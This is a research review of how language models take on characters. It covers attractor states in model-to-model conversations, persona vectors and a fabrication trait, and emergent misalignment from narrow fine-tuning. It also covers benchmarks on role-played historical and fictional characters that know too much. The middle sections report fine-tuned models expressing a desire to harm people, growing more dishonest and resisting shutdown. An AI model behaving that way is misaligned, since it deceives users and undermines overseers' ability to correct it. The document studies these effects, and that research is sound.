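Two models in conversation can push each other further and further in one direction if each reply depends mostly on the message before it. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic in which more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to little more than symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's habits.

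Ko and Geiping looked for such end points more systematically. They had seven models hold 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, either with a copy of themselves or with a different model. They then used an embedding model to turn each reply into a vector and subtracted the average vector for the topic.

Ko and Geiping found that when a model debated a copy of itself, its final replies clustered in a region specific to that model, which they call an attractor. The same pattern appeared when they told both copies simply to discuss the topic, so the assigned sides weren't the cause.

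In mixed pairs, they measured how far each model moved towards its partner's region. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the end points that models A and B reach with their own copies, and $m_A$ the end point that A reaches with B. The pull on A is

$$\alpha=\frac{(m_A-s_A)\cdot(s_B-s_A)}{\lVert s_B-s_A\rVert^2}$$

A value of 0 means A didn't move towards B's usual end point, and 1 means it moved the full distance in that direction. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67. Haiku's partners also started commenting on the conversation itself, as Haiku tends to do. Models also moved sideways, by roughly 0.8 of the distance between the two usual end points, so the pull describes only part of the change.

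Opinions followed no single pattern. GPT models assigned to oppose a statement sometimes became more supportive of it, while Grok 4.1 stayed strongly supportive throughout.

These results show that conversations between models settle into habits particular to each model. They don't show whether those habits lie outside the assistant character, because Ko and Geiping compared the meaning of the text and didn't measure position on the Assistant Axis. Many of the commercial models they tested were small, cheap versions. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 took part only in ten-turn conversations with itself.

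### A direction for making things up

The Assistant Axis grew out of persona vectors, an earlier method by Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) that finds a direction for a single trait. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) describe the calculation as the difference between a model's activations under an evil system prompt and under a kind one.

One of the traits is a tendency to fabricate. *Steering at the Source* (2026), which also extracts persona vectors, defines it as making up details to appear more knowledgeable when uncertain, so that the model "acts as if it knows the answer". Marks and colleagues report that persona vectors can produce the traits they represent, and that system prompts, examples in the conversation and training data can all strengthen or weaken them. A model's character may therefore help determine how readily it fabricates, since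 two characters with the same knowledge could differ in whether they bluff or admit ignorance.

But a general tendency to bluff is different from a signal that a particular fact is missing. The features that distinguished Michael Jordan from the unknown Michael Batkin provide such a signal, at least for names. Pushing a model away from fabrication might make it decline to answer questions about botanists it has never encountered, or it might just make it decline questions it could have answered.

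Marks and colleagues, making a different point, describe a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have written the mistake deliberately or may believe it. Similarly, a fabricated answer can come from a character that bluffs or from a network that has learned something false. Changing the character would fix only the bluffing.

The persona account also bears on how developers teach abstention. Marks and colleagues predict that training a model to keep its system prompt confidential by saying it doesn't know the contents would make the Assistant more willing to lie, whereas training it to say it can't reveal them would not. By the same reasoning, training a model to say "I don't know" when it knows the answer could teach dishonesty as well as over-abstention. Marks and colleagues report no experiment on this.

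A model could also learn to give a false "I don't know" without any of its characters lying. In another example from the same source, a model can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to play a dishonest Alice, or it might answer those questions as Bob, who really doesn't know.

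### How narrow training data changes the character

Fine-tuning can change the default character before a conversation starts. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on outdated names for birds, and it then answered unrelated questions as if it lived in the nineteenth century, stating for example that the United States has 38 states. Marks and colleagues' explanation is that the bird names are evidence about the speaker, since someone who uses them is more likely to live at a time when there were 38 states.

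They explain emergent misalignment in the same way. Models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests went on to express a desire to harm people. This effect disappeared when the training prompts asked for insecure code, which makes writing it a sign of obedience instead of malice.

Until recently, researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets with such side effects. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) automated the search and found 6,575, each with about 150 prompts and replies. They looked for eight behaviours, including speaking as if in the nineteenth century, acting distressed and resisting shutdown. They fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B on each candidate dataset and kept those that made the target behaviour more common than usual. Other models judged whether the data looked ordinary and whether its effect was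 easy to predict.

They then fine-tuned five other open models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, on the same datasets:

| Datasets | Share that affected all five models |
|---|---|
| All | 72% |
| For the nineteenth-century persona | 85% |
| For unsafe replies about drunk driving | 55% |
| With effects that AI auditors predicted | 84% |
| With effects that no AI auditor predicted | 53% |

People found the effects hard to predict. In a test on 64 of the datasets, 21 machine-learning researchers were right 63% of the time when naming a behaviour the data induced, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86%, partly because it often named resistance to shutdown, which two-thirds of these datasets happened to increase.

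Since the search kept only successes, it can't show how often ordinary training data has side effects. The behaviours were often still uncommon after fine-tuning, and some effects didn't reappear when the researchers repeated the fine-tuning. For larger models, the evidence is individual cases. Ye and colleagues mention that a business skills dataset made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, which was discovered only after the model's release. Marks and colleagues cite work on GPT-4o in which a feature that was active on quotes from morally questionable characters also controlled emergent misalignment.

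Li and colleagues dispute the persona explanation. They fine-tuned six open models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, on data such as bad medical advice and insecure code, then tested them on 822 other prompts. They used each model's activations from before fine-tuning to measure how far each prompt lay from the average training prompt. The farther away a prompt was, the less harmful the answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73. There was almost no such relation before fine-tuning. Giving the same content a different format, such as turning medical advice into program code, roughly halved the effect. When they assigned a harmful persona through a prompt, distance made no difference.

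This is good evidence against a complete switch to an evil character. It is consistent with a weaker version of the persona account, in which fine-tuning makes a character more likely in some contexts than in others. But the weaker version is less useful, because predicting those contexts requires something like Li and colleagues' distance measure.

Two more studies suggest that the change is less unified than a new character would be. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight behaviours separately and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had changed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, but that this depended largely on differences in reply length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could move models back and forth between good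 and bad behaviour.

The bird-name data seems harder to explain by distance, since a question about the number of states has little in common with one about birds. But the distance measure depends on a network's activations, where the two questions may be closer than they look to a reader. Applying the measure to the bird-name data would be a fair test between the two explanations.

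## Characters that should know less than the model

The model fine-tuned on old bird names took on a nineteenth-century outlook without being asked to. When users do ask a model to play someone from the past, it often answers with modern knowledge where the character should say "I don't know".

### Three boundaries

Suppose a museum's chatbot plays the Roman senator Cicero as he was in 50 BC. It has to distinguish what Cicero knew that year from what he learned later and from what only the model knows. Cicero lived to hear of Julius Caesar's murder in 44 BC, for example, but the character couldn't know of it yet.

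| Question | Model knows? | Cicero ever knew? | Cicero knew in 50 BC? | Good reply in character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who was consul with you? | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Gaius Antonius." |
| Who murdered Caesar? | Yes | Yes | No | "Murdered? Caesar is alive." |
| Which smartphone do you like best? | Yes | No | No | "What is a smartphone?" |
| What did you eat on the morning you became consul? | No | Yes | Yes | "I no longer remember." |

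In the last row, the character knows more than the model. A novelist could make up a meal of bread and figs for Cicero, but a museum visitor might take the invented detail as historical fact.

Testing whether a model can play a character who doesn't know a fact is informative only if the model itself knows it. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) makes this point about models told to reason as if it were an earlier date. It counts even a correct prediction as a failure if the model used knowledge from after that date.

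### Why models answer anyway

The signals of unfamiliarity described earlier don't help here, because the question is familiar to the model. The word "smartphone" might lead a model playing Cicero to answer, just as a familiar name can keep a model from abstaining. To stay in character, the model has to leave out knowledge it would normally use.

Playing a character who knows less doesn't seem to remove the model's own knowledge. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play figures such as Darwin, who in 1882 would have believed that light travels through an ether. They used probes that separate true statements from false ones based on the model's activations, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones 1. Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character raised the score of the characters' outdated beliefs by only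 0.05. The probes may track how plausible a statement sounds instead of whether the model believes it, but fine-tuning changed the model's answers much more than its activations.

The habit of being helpful also encourages the model to answer. Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Incongruence*, asked models playing dead historical figures about American presidents. One model played a Marie Curie who didn't know the 46th president and asked her husband, who told her it was Joe Biden. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 18.7% of questions about presidents after the character's death but gave an answer to 93.8%, so it did both on at least 12.5%. The prompt told models to output only the answer, which probably discouraged abstention.

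A lively answer may also please the user more than a puzzled one. In *TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024), the GPT-4 judge seemed to score characters higher when they revealed too much. It gave slightly lower personality scores to a method that made characters admit ignorance more often (6.02 out of 7, compared with 6.26). These scores come from a model rather than from users, but developers often use such judges in training.

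Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, suggests another cause. Fiction often tells the reader what a character failed to notice, so a model trained on novels learns to write with full knowledge of the scene.

### Recognising a boundary without respecting it

*CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models fail to identify the limits of a character's knowledge or identify them and answer anyway. It used 40 real and fictional characters from five cultural regions. A yes-or-no question asked whether the character knew of something, such as a modern invention or a person from another story. A separate multiple-choice question asked for a fact about that thing and included an option to abstain.

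| Model | Recognised the boundary | Abstained | Recognised it but answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 18.9% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 45.2% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0% | 64.4% | 33.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 37.5% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 87.8% | 41.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.6% | 59.5% | 24.7% |

Han and colleagues then checked whether the models knew the facts they had revealed about people from other worlds by asking each model again while it played that person. GPT-5.5 was right in 510 of the 519 cases where it had recognised the boundary but picked the true answer, so lucky guessing can't explain its failures. Only 60 cases qualified for GPT-4o, so this check explains little of its much larger gap.

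The first column may overstate how well the models did, because the right answer to every yes-or-no question was "no". The test also had no questions that the character should have answered, so a model that always abstained would have looked perfect.

### Training scenes that show ignorance

Shao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Character-LLM*, tried to teach ignorance by example. They fine-tuned a separate copy of LLaMA 7B for each of nine characters, including Beethoven, Cleopatra and Hermione Granger:

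1. Take a description of the character's life, usually from Wikipedia.
2. Have GPT-3.5 list scenes that probably occurred, then write each one out with dialogue and the character's thoughts.
3. Add fewer than 100 "protective scenes", in which someone keeps asking about things the character couldn't know and the character is baffled.
4. Fine-tune the model on all the scenes, about 1,400 to 2,200 per character.

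When asked how to write a sorting program in Python, the Beethoven model trained without protective scenes answered the question, while the one trained with them responded as if it didn't understand and asked for an explanation. Protective scenes would be well suited to questions like asking Cicero about smartphones, but Shao and colleagues support their effect mainly with examples like the Beethoven one. The test was also easy. Ahn and colleagues counted only 57 questions about the future among its 1,307, and all 57 were about a different era or story. None was like asking Cicero in 50 BC about Caesar's murder, which happened six years later.

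The same model also shows the opposite failure. The trained Beethoven said that his mother helped him in his early years in Vienna by working there as a seamstress, but she had died in Bonn five years before he settled in Vienna. Shao and colleagues praise the answer for its memories and emotion. GPT-3.5 had invented many details in the training scenes, and learning from them probably taught the model to invent more. Protective scenes don't address this, because they cover only subjects the character wouldn't know about.

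### Characters who invent their own past

In *Tell Me What You Don't Know*, Liu, An and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of failure. GPT-4o scored replies from 0 to 2, and these scores are averages over nine aspects of quality, so they don't measure how often the models abstained.

| Kind of question | Example for Gandalf | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 1.98 | 1.87 |
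| About another fictional world | Who murdered Harry Potter's parents? | 1.99 | 1.97 |
| Contradicts the description | How can I become as omnipotent as you? | 1.81 | 1.61 |
| False claim about the story | How did you use invisibility spells to evade the Black Riders? | 1.49 | 1.08 |
| Event the character missed | Were you there when Goldberry said goodbye to Frodo? | 1.38 | 0.88 |

Models did worst on the last two kinds, often answering as if the character had been at events that the character had missed. Gandalf and Goldberry are in the same story, so nothing in the wording points to a problem.

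GPT-4o's near-perfect score on other fictional worlds seems to conflict with its 18.9% abstention rate in *CHARM*. The difference in format is a likely reason. Liu and colleagues let the model reply freely, while Han and colleagues gave it four possible answers, which may have encouraged it to choose one.

Liu and colleagues found a matching pattern in the models' activations. Probes detected conflicts with the prompt more accurately than conflicts with the original novel. On a two-dimensional map of the activations, questions about other worlds lay in a separate region, where models tended to abstain. Most questions with false claims or missed events overlapped with ordinary ones, and models tended to answer them directly. So when a character invents its own past, the model may not have detected the error, which is a different failure from revealing knowledge it recognises as forbidden.

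They then tried to shift the activations towards the region where models abstain. For each character and layer, they paired conflicting questions with ordinary ones and subtracted the average activations for the ordinary questions from those for the conflicting ones. Lu and colleagues also subtracted averages to find the Assistant Axis. They then set to zero any component whose difference varied too much between pairs. For example, if three pairs differ by (2, 1), (2, −3) and (2, 5), the average is (2, 1), but the second component varies so much that the direction becomes (2, 0). Shifting a model's activations along this direction should make it more likely to abstain, without any training. The table averages the results for four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute and trains a small add-on to the network.

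| Method | Ordinary | Other world | Contradicts description | False claim | Missed event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 1.87 | 1.81 | 1.51 | 1.04 | 0.94 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.75 | 1.97 | 1.62 | 1.15 | 1.02 |
| LoRA | 1.72 | 1.95 | 1.58 | 1.18 | 1.15 |
| Activation editing | 1.86 | 1.94 | 1.66 | 1.15 | 1.07 |

Editing preserved ordinary replies better than either kind of training, but its gains on the hardest questions were small. When people scored the replies, the score for missed events was 1.02 with editing, the same as with prompting, and 1.14 with either kind of training. Editing relies on a direction that separates two groups of questions, so it can't help much where the model barely distinguishes them.

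### A fixed moment in a story

To respect the third boundary, a model must date the event, recall when the character is speaking and compare the two. Bai and colleagues found weaknesses in the second step. When Llama played a dead historical figure, a probe correctly identified whether the character was dead in only about 85% of cases, compared with nearly 100% when the model described the person. Another set of probes did worse the closer a date was to the character's death. This fits the models' behaviour, since the rate at which Llama and Claude abstained rose gradually around the year of death.

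*TimeChara* contains 10,895 questions for 14 characters from four series of novels, each fixed at a point in the plot. A first-year Harry Potter, for example, shouldn't know whom he will marry. The prompt told models not to mention later events. Ahn and colleagues also tried a method that asks the same model to date the scene in the question and check whether the character was there. It then adds a hint, such as a warning that the event is still in the future. These are GPT-4o's shares of consistent answers on a sample of 600 questions:

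| Question about | Prompt only | With hints | With hints and passages from earlier in the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| The future | 46.0% | 94.5% | 95.5% |
| A past event the character missed | 74.0% | 84.0% | 89.0% |
| A past event the character attended | 90.0% | 83.0% | 86.0% |
| Other past facts, including false claims | 65.5% | 68.5% | 79.5% |

GPT-4o could evidently place most events in time when that was its only task, but didn't do so reliably while playing the character. The hints somewhat reduced accuracy on events the character had attended, because the dating step was sometimes wrong.

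Saying that something is absent can still reveal that it exists. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) describes a narrator in a *Toy Story* game who wrote that "no sight or sound reveals the presence of Buzz Lightyear" before any toy had heard of Buzz.

Another approach is to control which passages the model can look up. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Staying In Character*, built a memory that stores scenes from each character's point of view and labels every fact with the characters who could know it. They tested it on 4,386 questions about eight novels. With an ordinary search of the book, the model correctly answered 63.8% of the questions its character could know the answer to, but abstained on only 10.0% of those the character could not. With the new memory, it answered 68.1% of the first group correctly and abstained on 81.2% of the second.

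The comparison gives the new system an advantage, because labels of the same kind decided both what it could retrieve and which questions counted as forbidden. It therefore shows that a model can follow good labels, but not that it could work out the labels itself. There is also still a trade-off between abstention and recall, as removing the first-person scenes raised correct answers to 79.6% but lowered abstention to 47.0%.

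### Secrets in the prompt

In games and simulations, a model often receives the whole scene and a description of what its character can see or hear. In one of Zhang's tests, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse. A character who doesn't speak Spanish then tells a companion about it.

Zhang wrote 480 such scenes, each with a twin in which the hidden object and place are different. The main measure is the percentage of replies that mention the scene's own secret minus the percentage that mention the twin's, which cancels out guessing. For example, if 80% mention the scene's own secret and 5% mention the twin's, the score is 75 points. Eleven open-weight models averaged 67 points when the character couldn't understand the speech and 72 when it couldn't hear it. Most of these models correctly stated the character's limits when asked directly, so the pattern in *CHARM*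 also holds when the secret is in the prompt.

Leading commercial models did much better, though not in every format. For the last two columns, Zhang used a sparser prompt, then changed its instructions, character description, layout and question.

| Model | Foreign speech | Unheard speech | Unheard speech, sparse prompt | Same, after the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
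| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 21.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.2 | 78.3 | 6.2 | 67.2 |

The commercial models still used about 99% of the information their characters were allowed to have, so they weren't just saying less. But a good score in one format can be misleading, since changing only the layout raised Gemma 4 31B from 0 to 62 points.

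More reasoning helped Sonnet, lowering its score for foreign speech from 26 to 3, but did little for most open models. The most reliable fix was to decide outside the model what the character could perceive, and to replace each hidden event with its visible part, such as "Alex appears to put something away." This lowered the open models' average from 61 points to zero without reducing their use of permitted information.

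That solution depends on the software tracking who can perceive what. It can easily hide a Spanish sentence, but it can't remove what a model learned in pretraining, so a model playing Cicero still has information about smartphones.

### Writing from within a period

One way to keep later knowledge out of a model is to train it only on old text, as the makers of talkie did with English from before 1931. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares this with prompting and fine-tuning. In its 866 questions, a model must answer as a writer from a given time and setting between 1831 and 1930, such as an American fashion writer in the 1870s. Most of the reference answers come from 187 texts of the period. Some questions call for a missing sentence and others for a new passage or a line of dialogue. Sixty-two of the questions need information not yet known at the time.

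Underwood and colleagues measured the probability that open models assigned to authentic answers and to false or anachronistic ones, and found that models trained on period text did better. On fill-in questions, the base version of talkie preferred the authentic answer 39.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for a version trained on web text. Fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 7B on period text raised its rate from 8.6% to 36.2%.

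The ranking changed when models had to write their own answers. All scores are out of 100, and the last column measures how well the style fits the requested date.

| Model | Method | Fill-in | New passages | Knowledge | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, conversational version | Trained on period text | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 87.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompt | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Fine-tuned on period text | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 98.9 |
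| GPT-6 Astra | Prompt | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 |

Fine-tuning improved GPT-4.1's period style but made the model worse at fill-in questions. Talkie's low scores show that lacking modern knowledge isn't enough to write well as someone from 1880, but they don't show that period training is a bad method, because Talkie is far smaller than the leading models. The description of the writer also matters. GPT-5.4's score for new passages fell from 68.0 to 54.3 when it got the wrong description.

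Even the best models tend towards caricature, with too many thees and thous and excessively pious women. When reasoning models compared their own weak answers with authentic text, they rated the authentic text as better 71% to 84% of the time. The main results combine questions about things not yet known in the character's time with other knowledge questions, so they don't show how often a model playing a historical character admits ignorance.

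### When to leave the role

A user of the museum's chatbot may believe something false, or may believe what Cicero says. Ahn and colleagues argue for keeping characters within the limits of their knowledge because this makes stories more immersive and avoids spoilers. Someone halfway through the Harry Potter books won't want a model to step out of character to correct a wrong guess about the ending.

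Liu and colleagues, however, warn that a character who accepts a question's false premise can spread misinformation. Underwood and colleagues worry that students who ask what Victorians thought will get a caricature. A convincing performance makes both problems worse because the user has less reason to doubt what the character says.

There is also a case for looser limits. Shao and colleagues see potential in letting great thinkers of the past draw on modern knowledge, and Bai and colleagues call it an open question how such characters should behave. A visitor might enjoy hearing Cicero's opinion of social media, which is reasonable as long as the visitor has chosen this and doesn't mistake the reply for history.

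A model can make many corrections without leaving the role. If someone asks a first-year Harry how he got into Slytherin, he can reply that he is in Gryffindor. Cicero can say that Caesar is alive, but he can't correct an error he would have shared. If a visitor with a fever asks him for a remedy, a historically accurate answer could be dangerous, so the model should drop the role, give safe advice and offer to resume.

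The decision to let a character know less than the model should depend on whether the user is likely to act on the answer outside the story. A character who has never heard of smartphones harms nobody, but one who confidently states a false belief about medicine might. Training can make characters more likely to maintain such beliefs when challenged. Sturgeon and colleagues had their characters state a false belief of the period and then challenged it. Llama maintained the belief 14% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 62% of the time after more thorough training in the character's worldview.

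Most of these benchmarks score a model only on how well it stays in character. A developer who relied only on these benchmarks could build a Cicero character that never mentions smartphones but prescribes Roman medicine to a sick user.
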